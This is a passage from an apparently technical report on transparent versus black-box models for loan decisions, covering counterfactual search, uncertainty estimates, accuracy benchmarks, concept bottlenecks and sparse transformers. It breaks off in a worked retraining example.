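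An additive model has no boxes, but the lender can still search it exactly. In the earlier example, the constant was −0.2, incomes of 20, 40 and 60 contributed −1.4, −0.2 and +0.7, and debts of 5, 10 and 15 contributed +0.5, 0 and −0.6. We can write the search as an integer program, a problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. Each possible income and each possible debt gets a variable that is 1 if we choose that value and 0 if not. The program then asks for the choice that

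- uses exactly one income and one debt
- gives a total score of at least 0
- has the lowest total cost of change

With three incomes and three debts, we can check all nine combinations by hand. Cutting the debt to 5 gives 0.1 at a cost of 10. Raising the income to 60 and cutting the debt to 10 gives 0.5 at a cost of 25. No combination with a cost below 10 reaches 0. A model with 20 features and ten values for each has 10²⁰ combinations, so the lender needs a solver. The solver splits the combinations into groups and calculates a lower bound on the cost within each group. It discards every group whose lower bound is above the cost of the best solution so far. When no groups are left, it has proved that its best solution has the lowest possible cost or, if it found none, that no solution exists.

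The same program works for scoring systems, with points in place of the curves. In the RiskSLIM score for released prisoners, every item concerns past arrests or age at release, so the program would show that a prisoner with a high score has no recourse. A regulator might want to know this before a parole board adopts the score.

Vidal and Ferry describe a program of this kind for linear models, which Ustun and colleagues published in 2019. It lets the user lock a feature, allow it to move in only one direction, or set a separate penalty for changing it. Later programs also choose the order of the steps, which matters when one change makes the next one easier. Others search for a few actions that would help many refused applicants at once. One recent method, SOGAR, sorts refused applicants into the leaves of a shallow tree and gives each leaf one recommendation. A regulator could read such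 a tree much faster than thousands of individual explanations.

### The same search methods on three kinds of model

A lender can also search for counterfactuals with a general-purpose method that ignores the structure of its transparent model. In *Benchmarking Instance-Centric Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI*, Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2022) ran four search methods on a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network, and found that the kind of model had little effect on the counterfactuals.

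The survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes "instance-centric" methods as those that search for counterfactuals using new loss functions and optimisation algorithms. According to the survey, these methods are more likely than others to produce counterfactuals that are implausible, infeasible or too similar to one another, unless the loss function addresses these problems.

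The benchmark's result is evidence against the idea that a transparent model automatically gives better counterfactuals. This is consistent with how these searches work, since they query a model or follow its slope and don't use the list of leaves that a person could read from a tree. To benefit from transparency, the lender has to use a search designed for the model's form.

### Exact search in opaque models

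Exact search also works for some models that are not transparent. Vidal and Ferry describe OCEAN, a program for random forests and similar collections of trees. It chooses one leaf in every tree so that a single set of feature values leads to all the chosen leaves and their combined vote favours the desired outcome. Among the choices that meet these conditions, it finds the one with the smallest change to the input. OCEAN can also exclude implausible results by adding an isolation forest, a set of trees that identifies outliers.

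Researchers have written similar programs for nearest-neighbour models and neural networks. Vidal and Ferry still consider deep networks and large forests difficult, but they think the extra work is worthwhile because gradient-based searches can "spectacularly overshoot" the necessary change or miss a counterfactual that exists. Users need not wait long for an answer, since one recent method maps the counterfactuals in advance and then answers each query within milliseconds.

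A lender with a random forest can therefore prove that a counterfactual is the smallest possible, so the need for such a proof is not a reason to replace the forest. But the proof requires a solver and full access to the forest, and the applicant has to trust that the lender ran the solver properly. If the lender publishes the loan rule, the applicant can repeat the proof on paper.

The lender may sometimes be able to replace the forest. Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that any random forest can be turned into a single decision tree that gives exactly the same answers, and their algorithm finds the smallest such tree. If that tree is short, the lender gets a readable model without changing any decisions, but it may be far too large to read. A hybrid model is a compromise, in which a rule list decides the cases it covers and passes the rest to a black box. Vidal and Ferry report that the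 designer can control what share of cases the rule list decides, but a black box still judges the remaining applicants.

### Uncertainty without neural networks

Statisticians have long had ways to estimate uncertainty for simple models. A Bayesian version of the loan rule replaces each fixed weight with a range of plausible values. We can rewrite the rule around a typical applicant without changing it:

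s = −1 + 0.1 × (income − 40) − 0.2 × (debt − 15)

Suppose the data leave the constant −1 uncertain by a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight of income by 0.01 and the weight of debt by 0.02, and that these errors are independent. The standard deviation of an applicant's score is then

√[0.1² + (0.01 × (income − 40))² + (0.02 × (debt − 15))²]

For the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15, this is 0.1. One standard deviation either side of her score gives a repayment probability between 0.25 and 0.29. For the man with an income of 400 and a debt of 195, it is 5.1, and the same calculation gives anything from 0.002 to 0.98. The ordinary rule gave both of them 0.27. The Bayesian rule is nearly as easy to read, and it shows that the lender knows almost nothing about him. (Even this range assumes that a straight-line rule still holds at such incomes.)

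The same formula can improve the counterfactual. At the closest approved point, an income of 42 and a debt of 11, the score is exactly 0, so the right weights are as likely to lead to refusal as to approval. At an income of 42.5 and a debt of 10, the score is 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.14, which raises her chance of approval under the right weights to about 96%. The size of the change increases only from 4.47 to 5.6.

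For a tree, the lender can count the records in each leaf. If it starts by treating every repayment rate as equally likely, then after r repayments by n customers its estimate is (r + 1)/(n + 2). The two closest approving leaves in the made-up tree look almost equally good on this estimate, but the entropy formulas tell them apart:

| Leaf | Records | Estimated chance of repayment | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
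|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.002 |
| C | 4 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.11 |

There is a 19% chance that the true repayment rate in leaf C is below one half, in which case the tree should refuse everyone there. For leaf A, the chance is practically zero. The lender could tell the applicant that an income of 45 and a debt of 14 is the smallest change that works, but that it has seen only four such customers. It could add that a debt of 9 is a slightly larger change but is backed by 400 records. The applicant can check the boxes and the counts herself. This comes close to what Sokol and colleagues propose without needing a neural network.

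Customer counts can mislead when a leaf is large. The man with an income of 400 and a debt of 195 falls into leaf E, where 400 of 500 customers repaid, so the tree approves him with little apparent doubt. But all 500 may be unlike him, because the leaf has no upper limit. Sokol and colleagues mention closing every leaf on all sides as a remedy. If the lender ends leaf E at the highest income and debt among those 500 customers, he falls outside every leaf and the lender can see it has no relevant data. They use the example to show that slightly changing a model's form can drastically alter its predictions and their uncertainty.

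Sokol and colleagues make a similar point about linear models. In an ordinary linear model, the best route to a counterfactual runs at a right angle to the boundary, as in the 4.47 calculation. If the model also represents where the data are, the best route bends towards regions with more records. The two models give the applicant different advice, but Sokol and colleagues don't consider this a fault, because each answer follows from assumptions that she or her lawyer can inspect.

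An additive model can have an interval around each curve. The explainable boosting machine already averages models fitted to different parts of the data, so the spread of their curves shows where the average is unreliable. Suppose these models agree on everything except the contribution of a debt of 5, which they put between +0.3 and +0.7. At an income of 40, the applicant's score with that debt then ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, so some of the models would still refuse her. When two features rise and fall together, the models may disagree about how to divide an effect between the two curves while agreeing about the total. The separate intervals then overstate the uncertainty in the total.

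### Listing all the good trees

The lender can also examine the whole Rashomon set. Vidal and Ferry describe algorithms that list every sparse decision tree whose error is close to the best. Each of these trees is readable and accurate, and together they can serve as an ensemble. If 95% of them would approve the applicant at one counterfactual and 60% at another, approval at the first depends much less on which tree the lender chose.

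A complete list quickly becomes too long to handle. One algorithm produces the trees in order, best first, so that the lender can stop when it has enough. Newer algorithms find most of the set in much less time but can't guarantee that they find all of it. Without listing the models, other methods for additive models and scoring systems calculate how far a property, such as the importance of a feature or the size of a gap between groups, can vary among good models.

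The share of trees that agree changes with the margin of error that defines the set and with how many trees are near-copies, since 50 trees that differ only in one unimportant question count as 50 votes. The share is not a probability, so a lender should treat disagreement as a warning and not read much into the exact percentage.

### Whether a separate explainer spoils transparency

Someone who chose a transparent model to avoid separate explanations may object to adding a counterfactual search. Sokol and colleagues say this objection is easy to refute, because the main effort goes into modelling the data well and the counterfactuals are only a by-product of good uncertainty estimates. This reply is weak because their search has its own weights, sampling radius and stopping rule, and an applicant could reasonably ask how these affected her explanation.

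The arithmetic above gives a better answer to Rudin's objection that separate explanations may not match the model, and that nobody can tell when they don't. With the loan rule, the applicant can calculate her score at the suggested point, confirm that it is at least 0, and prove that no smaller change would do. The search saves her some work, but she doesn't have to trust it. She can also redo the calculation with a distance measure that suits her.

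Uncertainty estimates threaten transparency more than counterfactuals do. A Bayesian rule with three weights has three standard deviations and, in general, three correlations. A reader can manage those numbers, but nobody can read 10,000 trees, even short ones. If the lender averaged the trees' predictions to make its decisions, it would have a random forest again. It can avoid this by deciding every case with one published tree and using the others only to estimate how uncertain each decision is.

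Sokol and colleagues admit that uncertainty can make explanations harder for lay people. They suggest that when little is at stake, a transparent model without uncertainty estimates may be enough.

### Training a network to have better counterfactuals

A lender that wants to keep a neural network can try to change what the network learns. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, argue that a model should be held responsible for the quality of its counterfactuals, instead of leaving the problem to the search method. Their procedure repeats these steps throughout training:

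1. Pick some training cases and search for counterfactuals under the network as it currently stands.
2. Pair each finished counterfactual with a real case that has the desired outcome.
3. Save some unfinished counterfactuals, in which no feature has changed by more than a small amount.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the total penalty.

The penalty is

prediction error + λ₁ × [E(real case) − E(counterfactual)] + λ₂ × (error on unfinished counterfactuals) + λ₃ × (size of the energies)

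E is an energy like the one in ECCCo, low for typical inputs. The second term trains the network to assign low energy to real cases and higher energy to its current counterfactuals. As the counterfactuals become more realistic, the two energies move closer together. The third term trains the network to keep its original prediction when the input changes slightly. The last term keeps the energies from growing too large.

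The procedure can also protect a feature that people can't change, such as age. Before comparing a counterfactual with a real case, it gives both the same age, so the network isn't penalized for an unrealistic age and has to make the counterfactual realistic through its other features. Altmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with a linear loan model based on debt and age. The model is about equally sensitive to both after ordinary training, but counterfactual training tilts the decision boundary so that age matters less and reducing debt helps an applicant more.

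They compared the new training with ordinary training on nine datasets, using ECCCo to search for counterfactuals. Results on the four real tabular datasets were mixed. Implausibility here means the average distance from a counterfactual to real cases with the desired outcome. The last two columns show how often the search found a valid counterfactual when age had to stay the same.

| Data | Fall in implausibility | Fall in cost with age fixed | Valid, ordinary training | Valid, counterfactual training |
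|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 0% | 4% | 99% | 70% |
| California housing | 11% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card defaults | 10% | −18% | 100% | 74% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 66% | 100% | 97% |

Neither change on the census data was statistically significant. A second measure, which compares the counterfactuals as a group with the real cases as a group, improved more, by 25% to 63%. The best results came from artificial data, where this measure fell by 94% on one dataset of concentric circles.

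The costs cover only valid counterfactuals, so on the credit card data they exclude the quarter of cases in which the search failed. Altmeyer and colleagues don't regard the lower validity as a shortcoming, because their training deliberately removes unrealistic counterfactuals that require only small changes, and a longer search can find more valid ones. Applicants who receive no counterfactual may still consider it a shortcoming.

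When age was protected, the network stopped using it altogether on the credit card data but became more sensitive to it on Give Me Some Credit, with a median score of 0.71 compared with 0.16 after ordinary training. Give Me Some Credit was also the only dataset on which accuracy fell substantially. Altmeyer and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network's accuracy there came partly from meaningless patterns, because it dropped quickly when they made small changes to the inputs. On both credit datasets, the full procedure did no better on plausibility than a version with only some of its penalties.

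Training this way takes longer than usual, although doing so for only the second half still helped. It also gives the lender another way to influence what people are told. A feature the lender leaves unprotected may carry much of the information about age. A lender could also steer its explanations towards features that disadvantaged applicants find harder to change, such as education.

This training doesn't make the network easier to read, so nobody can inspect it to check whether the protection worked. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that protecting a feature makes a model less sensitive to it, but their proof covers only linear models and depends on assumptions about how the data are distributed. A lender with a linear model can read the weight on age and reduce or remove it without special training.

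## What accuracy a transparent model gives up

A lender that chooses a readable model may predict defaults less accurately than it would with a neural network. The theory of Rashomon sets doesn't guarantee that an accurate simple model exists, so researchers test many kinds of model on the same datasets to see how close the readable ones come to the most accurate.

Simple models did fairly well in older comparisons. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that they often had over 90% of the predictive power of complex models. Kuk, Bobek and Nalepa tested an untuned decision tree on six small datasets in *Comparing explanations from glass-box and black-box machine-learning models* (2022). The tree was about as accurate as the untuned black boxes on most of the datasets, but it did considerably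 worse than rules extracted from a black box on data about *Titanic* passengers. Newer benchmarks use more data and tune every model, which usually helps black boxes more than simple ones.

### Additive models and boosted trees

For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 tabular datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They rejected the rest for reasons such as duplication, artificial data and poor quality. According to *Position* (2026), 30 of the 51 call for a yes-or-no prediction, 8 for a choice among several classes and 13 for a number. Several of the 51 datasets are about credit.

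The researchers ran 16 kinds of model, of which the explainable boosting machine and linear or logistic regression are the easiest to read. They tried most models with their default settings and with 200 random alternatives. They chose among these settings by splitting the training records into eight parts and testing on each part after training on the other seven. The experiments took about 15 years of computing time in total.

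They summarised the results with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A model rated 400 points above another should do better on ten datasets out of eleven. An untuned random forest has a rating of 1000 by definition. This table shows some of the ratings. The "combined" column is for averages of several tuned versions of a model. The last column compares the tuned model with the best method on each dataset, and shows how much lower the best method's error was on average.

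| Model | Untuned | Tuned | Combined | Lower error of the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 | 7.8% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 | 9.0% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 | 9.4% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 | 9.8% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1202 | 1236 | 1292 | 15.0% |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 | 15.9% |

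Boosted trees are large collections of small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The explainable boosting machine did better than the random forest, which nobody can read, but worse than the three kinds of boosted trees once all were tuned. It scored 239 points below CatBoost, so it should beat CatBoost on about one dataset in five. Linear and logistic regression scored below 970 in every version.

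Elo ratings depend on how often one model beats another, so a model that was always slightly worse would have a very low rating. The last column is a better guide to the size of the gap. For yes-or-no predictions, the error is 1 minus the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose the explainable boosting machine has an AUC of 0.80, so its error is 0.20. If the best method's error is 15% lower, its error is 0.17 and its AUC is 0.83. A tuned CatBoost model with the average shortfall of 7.8% would then have an AUC of about 0.816, so choosing the readable model would lower the lender's AUC by about 0.016.

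These figures call for some caution. The "best method" is whichever model scored highest on each dataset, and no single model does that well on all of them. The explainable boosting machine also ran past the one-hour limit in a few cases, which helped it slightly. Most entries average eight models trained on different parts of the data, so a lender that publishes just one model may do a little worse.

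The developers of the explainable boosting machine report no accuracy gap in a smaller benchmark, which Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce. The model's AUC on census incomes was 0.928, against 0.927 for XGBoost, and both models had 0.981 on credit card fraud. On heart disease, its AUC was 0.898, against 0.895 for logistic regression and 0.851 for XGBoost. TabArena is better evidence because it covers 51 datasets and tunes the competing models, but the smaller benchmark shows that the gap can disappear on particular datasets.

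*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models do worse when the outcome depends on combinations of many features but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly on small datasets.

### Short trees, rules and scores

TabArena includes no short decision trees, rule lists or whole-number scoring systems. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods, including optimal sparse trees, on 216 datasets. It didn't test any black boxes, so its results show only which readable models do best.

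The comparison on the 79 yes-or-no datasets used the F1 score. For loans, this score would combine the share of predicted defaults that happen with the share of actual defaults that the model predicts. The explainable boosting machine had a slight advantage, and naive Bayes, a simple method, did poorly. The other methods, including logistic regression and both kinds of tree, did not rank in a consistent order. For predicting numbers, the explainable boosting machine was clearly among the best.

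The optimal sparse trees scored about the same as trees grown one question at a time, or slightly worse, but were much smaller. This supports Rudin's complaint that older algorithms use far more conditions than they need. The smaller trees took about a hundred times longer to train, which matters little to a lender that retrains once a year.

The explainable boosting machine was the best of the readable methods and still fell behind boosted trees in TabArena, so a lender that insists on a short tree will probably give up at least as much accuracy on average. None of these benchmarks tested a scoring system like RiskSLIM, so it is less clear how much accuracy a lender would lose by rounding everything to whole-number points.

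Billa and colleagues cite *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, an evaluation by Kruschel and colleagues, as strong evidence that readable models need not be less accurate. The evaluation concentrates on additive models, so it provides little evidence about short trees. Its results may also be consistent with TabArena's, since a model can be worse on most datasets without being much worse on any of them.

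### Foundation models for tables

A foundation model is a large model that developers train in advance on a broad range of data so that others can apply it to new tasks. TabPFN, the best-known one for tables, learned from a huge number of artificial datasets. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026) explains how it works. The lender gives TabPFN past loan records and a new application, and the model predicts the outcome in one pass without changing its weights.

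The second version of TabPFN could handle at most 10,000 training records and 500 features, which covered 33 of the 51 TabArena datasets. On those 33, it outperformed all the other kinds of model by a large margin. Over all 51 datasets, one of three foundation models had the best result on 29, and the explainable boosting machine on two. (Frank Hutter, one of the TabArena researchers, is affiliated with Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN.)

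Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) raised the limits to 50,000 records and 2,000 features. The company reports that this version, in a single pass, outperformed every other model on a reduced form of TabArena. Reports on *TabPFN-3* (2026) and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) followed, and Google and others have released competing models.

Newer foundation models do not always beat boosted trees. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) gives scores for TabPFN-3 and XGBoost on eight medical datasets. TabPFN-3 scored higher on diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885), but both differences were smaller than the variation between runs. XGBoost led by larger margins on two collections of intensive-care records, scoring 0.819 against 0.792 on one and 0.792 against 0.759 on the other. On the remaining four datasets, the scores differed by no more than 0.01.

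The accuracy gap between readable models and the best black box has probably grown on small tables, because foundation models raised the best scores there and additive models have not improved as much. There is less reason to think it has grown on large tables, where boosted trees were already strong. A lender with 2,000 past loans should include a foundation model in its comparison, because the results may show that the data contain more information than a readable model uses.

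TabPFN is also harder to disclose than an ordinary neural network. Its predictions depend on the past records supplied with each application, so an applicant would need the lender's customer data as well as the published weights to reproduce her decision. Prior Labs can convert TabPFN-2.5 into a small neural network or a collection of trees, which keeps most of its accuracy and runs much faster. The converted model doesn't need the records, but people still can't read it.

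Gupta and colleagues studied what the second version of TabPFN computes. They gave it data in which the outcome was a × b + c and trained a simple linear model to recover the product a × b from the network's internal values. This worked well in the middle layers, which suggests that TabPFN calculates the product before adding c. But they could not find a single way to read the coefficients of a linear relationship that worked across datasets supplied separately. An engineer who learned to interpret TabPFN on one lender's data might have to start again with another's.

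### Neural networks with readable parts

Some researchers try to close the gap by making part of a neural network readable. Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, add the curves of an additive model to a network that uses all the features together:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p) + G(x₁, …, x_p)

Each f is a readable curve, and G is the neural network. Some of these parts are randomly left out during training, so each curve has to predict as well as it can without the others. The combined model reportedly matches the accuracy of a similar black box.

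The curves show an applicant the effect of each feature on its own, but the output of the network G can outweigh them. Suppose the constant and the values from her curves add up to 0.6 and G contributes −0.9. Her score is −0.3 and the lender refuses her, although the part of the model she can read favours approval. The model is as opaque as G whenever G is large enough to change the decision.

In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) train a network, break its internal values down into a larger set of features that are rarely active, and look for a short rule that describes when each is active. The prediction is a weighted sum of these features. Each rule has two or three conditions on average, but one decision on German credit data involves about 19 active features, or about 55 conditions in total. On a forest cover dataset, one decision involves about 115.

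The rules are also approximate. In the census data, one feature's rule covers 76% of the people who strongly activate it, and another's covers only 38%. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post hoc and that some features have no rule. Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations therefore still applies to this part of the model.

### One dataset at a time

Elhadri and colleagues also compared their network with ordinary models on seven datasets. The table below gives F1 scores averaged over the classes. The last column shows how many points the better of the two simple models scores below XGBoost.

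| Data | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | XGBoost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.716 | 1.5 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.750 | 1.5 |
| Census incomes | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.815 | 2.8 |
| Spam emails | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 3.6 |
| Car ratings | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.974 | 4.2 |
| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 | 9.8 |
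| Gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 | 19.0 |

The average accuracy gap is about six points, but no single dataset has a gap close to that. The average greatly overstates the accuracy lost by using a transparent model on German credit and greatly understates it on the gesture data. Logistic regression is the better simple model on German credit, while the tree is better on most of the other datasets. A lender that tried only a tree on the credit data would have overestimated the gap by more than five points.

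Billa and colleagues trained a random forest to predict the difference between two readable methods' scores from general properties of the data, such as the number of records and the overlap between the classes. For yes-or-no problems, its predictions were rarely better than guessing the average difference every time. This doesn't prove that the gap between a readable model and a black box is equally hard to predict, but it gives the lender little reason to rely on an average gap when it can train both kinds of model on its own records.

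### What a point of accuracy costs

Each percentage point of accuracy lost adds 100 wrong decisions per 10,000. A lender can be wrong by lending to someone who defaults or by refusing someone who would have repaid. If a default costs the lender $5,000 and a lost customer $500, 100 extra errors cost it between $50,000 and $500,000, depending on which kind they are. The lender's accounts do not include the losses of applicants it wrongly refuses.

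AUC does not show which kind of error a model makes. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained an explainable boosting machine on the census data and counted its mistakes on 8,141 people. They then trained a second one with the help of a network already trained on all the records without their outcomes.

| Version | AUC | Wrongly predicted to be high earners | High earners missed | Errors per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
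| Ordinary | 0.929 | 378 | 646 | 1,258 |
| With a head start | 0.927 | 153 | 858 | 1,242 |

The two versions have similar AUCs and total errors, but the second version makes fewer than half as many errors of the first kind and a third more errors of the second kind. If these were loan decisions, the choice between the versions could matter more to the lender and its applicants than a one-point gap between a readable model and a black box. The lender can shift errors from one kind to the other by moving its approval threshold, so it should compare models at the thresholds it would use.

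A small gap in accuracy can also hide many changed decisions. Suppose a readable model makes 1,500 errors in 10,000 cases and a black box makes 1,400. The black box might correct 400 of the readable model's errors and make 300 new ones. Then 700 people get a different decision for a net reduction of 100 errors, and 300 of those people would have been better off with the readable model.

The lender also needs enough test cases to know whether the gap is real. If g is the measured gap, d is the share of cases in which exactly one model is right, and n is the number of test cases, the standard error of the gap is

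√[(d − g²) / n]

In the example, g is 0.01 and d is 0.07. With 10,000 cases, the standard error is 0.26 points, so a one-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. With 1,000 cases, the size of the whole German credit dataset, the standard error is 0.84 points, so a one-point gap could easily be chance.

### When better data matter more

No choice of model removes the errors due to aleatoric uncertainty. If 270 of 1,000 applicants with the same income and debt would repay, a lender who knows only those two features makes the fewest errors by refusing them all, and is still wrong about 270. A neural network using the same two features can do no better.

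Now suppose the lender also asks how long applicants have held their jobs. This splits them into 700 recent starters, of whom 70 would repay, and 300 long-standing employees, of whom 200 would. The lender can refuse the first group and approve the second. Adding this one question to the rule is enough to cut the lender's errors from 270 to 70 + 100 = 170, which raises accuracy by ten percentage points.

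TabArena tested models on the datasets as they stood, and Erickson and colleagues note that adding new features could improve the predictions and change the models' ranking. They also left out data in which conditions change over time, as a lender's do when unemployment rises. So the benchmark measures the readable model's disadvantage once the data has been chosen. In Rudin's work on New York's electrical grid, improving the data increased accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did.

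More data without known outcomes can also make a transparent model more accurate. On credit card fraud, Liyanage and Thayasivam's explainable boosting machine missed 26 of 123 frauds and raised 10 false alarms. With a head start from such data and better settings, it missed 18 and raised 3. These are small numbers from one test, but the improvement didn't require an opaque model to make the final prediction.

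A lender should seek better data first when all its models make the same mistakes, or when aleatoric uncertainty is high and it can obtain a relevant new feature. It has a stronger reason to consider a black box when boosted trees clearly beat an additive model on the same features, and searching for feature combinations missing from the additive model hasn't closed the gap. The data may then contain a pattern that no readable model has captured.

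### Concept bottlenecks for images and text

Searching for a short rule usually fails with images and text, because a single pixel or word means too little. A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem by using a neural network to predict concepts that people have named in advance, and then a simple model to predict the label from those concepts alone.

For example, a made-up model for knee x-rays might use two concepts, bone spurs and a narrowed joint, each scored from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). It predicts arthritis if this score is at least 0:

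s = 2 × spurs + 3 × narrowing − 2.5

A patient with spurs and no narrowing scores −0.5, so the model predicts no arthritis. A doctor can see that narrowing would have raised the score to 2.5 and changed the prediction. If she sees narrowing that the network missed, she can correct that concept and recalculate the score.

Only the second step is transparent. Nobody can see how the network classified the joint as not narrowed, and it might have relied on something irrelevant, like the word "portable" in Rudin's example. But the doctor can check the concept against the picture, which is much easier than checking the network.

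The method also has a subtler problem called concept leakage, in which the predicted concepts carry information unrelated to their names. Suppose two patients both have spurs and neither has a narrowed joint, but the network gives narrowing a value of 0.1 for the first and 0.4 for the second. The first scores 2 + 0.3 − 2.5 = −0.2, and the second scores 2 + 1.2 − 2.5 = 0.7, so the model predicts arthritis only for the second. If the network raised the second value because the patient's bones looked old, the narrowing value also carries information about age. A doctor who reads "spurs, no narrowing" for both patients can't explain why their predictions differ.

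Training encourages this leakage when it rewards correct labels as well as correct concepts, because the extra information improves the label predictions. Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 would give both patients a score of −0.5, but would also remove whatever accuracy the leak had added. Even rounded concepts can leak if there are many of them, since the network can use an irrelevant concept to encode other information. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites four earlier papers with leakage in their titles, including one about models that round their concepts.

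When a concept bottleneck matches a black box's accuracy, the named concepts may contain everything the black box uses, or the predicted concepts may be leaking, meaning that they carry information beyond what their names suggest. A researcher can test for this by replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones. If accuracy falls, the predicted concepts were probably leaking.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to language models that classify or generate text, using a layer in which each unit stands for a named concept. The paper claims the same accuracy as a comparable black box. It also describes an earlier method in which GPT-4 labels the concepts in a text and a linear model predicts the class from those labels. A person can read the linear model, but GPT-4, which produces the labels, is far less transparent than most of the black boxes in this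 comparison.

Generating text or other sequences is harder than classifying them, because the model needs far more information than a few concepts can hold. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) trains a model on protein sequences by minimising

error on hidden parts of the sequence + α × concept error + β × overlap penalty

The last term encourages the model to represent different things separately but, according to the paper, does not guarantee that it will. A user who changes one concept may therefore change something else.

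### Language models with few connections

Weight-sparse transformers are designed to make the whole network easier to read, rather than a single layer. A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. Its weights determine how strongly each unit affects others, and in an ordinary (dense) transformer almost all of them are nonzero. Training a weight-sparse transformer forces most weights to zero, so each unit has few connections for a researcher to trace.

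*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) measures whether this helps. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers cut the network down to the smallest part that could still do the task, which they call a circuit. On average, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar error on their training text. When the researchers removed only the circuit from the full network, performance on the task fell sharply, so the network depended on the circuit.

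*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests single weights. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had a meaning the researchers could identify and check. This was far less common in dense models, where the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

The loss in performance is harder to quantify for language models than for tabular data. According to the 2026 paper, sparse models retain "some language modeling capability", which is a much weaker claim than the equal accuracy reported for concept bottlenecks. The 16-fold figure compares models with similar error, so it doesn't show how much larger or more expensive the sparse model had to be. The 2026 experiments used small models, including a dense one with 70 million weights for comparison, and give no reason to expect that a readable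 model could yet replace a leading commercial one.

The 2025 paper also trains a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear "bridges" that translate between their internal values. Researchers could then study the sparse model to learn about the dense one. That would be a post hoc explanation, and like others of its kind, it may not accurately reflect how the dense model works.

A researcher could trace how a successful sparse model does one simple task, but a refused applicant could not follow every weight that affected the decision the way she could follow the loan rule. For now, an organisation that needs a language model has to accept a black box for most purposes.

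### Counterfactuals from the language model itself

Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess application letters. Because the model can write, the lender can ask it directly for a counterfactual: change this letter as little as possible so that you would approve the loan. The answer will be fluent and easy to understand, but the model may be wrong about its own behaviour. The lender can test it in four steps:

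1. Give the model the original letter and record its decision.
2. Ask it to rewrite the letter so that the decision would change.
3. Give it only the rewritten letter, in a new conversation, and record the decision.
4. Look for a smaller change that also works.

The third step tests validity, and the fourth tests whether the change is minimal. Since a language model can give different answers to the same letter, the lender should repeat the first and third steps several times.

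In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied whether the counterfactuals that language models give are valid and minimal. When asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave a valid one, but it was far from minimal. When asked for the smallest possible change, they tended to change too little to alter the decision. Both results held across several models and datasets.

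In the loan example, suppose the model approves people with a debt of 15 once their income reaches 50. An applicant with that debt and an income of 40 might be told that 200 would be enough, which is true but doesn't help her. If the lender asks for the smallest change, she might be told 42, which does more harm because it looks like useful advice. She could reach that income, apply again and be refused.

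The lender can catch the second error by running the model once on the changed letter, but to correct the first it would have to rule out too many smaller changes. In a 100-word letter, there are 100 ways to delete one word, 4,950 to delete two and 161,700 to delete three, not counting replacements.

For a single number in the letter, an ordinary search works better than asking the model. If the model refuses the applicant at an income of 40 thousand and approves her at 200 thousand, the lender can try 120 thousand, then keep trying the midpoint of whichever half contains the change. Eight runs narrow the threshold to within about 0.6 thousand, if the model approves every income above some point and always gives the same decision for the same letter. The lender does not need the model to explain its reasoning, and it can show an auditor every letter it tried and every decision the model gave.

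## Whether counterfactuals survive a change of model

A lender can check a counterfactual against its model on the day it sends the explanation, but it may retrain the model before the applicant has made the suggested change. The lender may then still refuse her, even though the advice was correct when she received it.

### The loan rule after retraining

Suppose the lender retrains the loan rule, s = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 2, on newer records and gets

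s = 0.15 × income − 0.1 × debt − 5.5

The applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 now scores 6 − 1.5 − 5.5 = −1, exactly as before. Her own score gives no sign that anything has changed, but a thousand of debt now counts half as much as it did, and a thousand of income counts half as much again. This affects the changes she might have made:

| Change | Distance | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
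| Debt to 10 | 5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Income to 42, debt to 11 | 4.47 | 0 | −0.3 |
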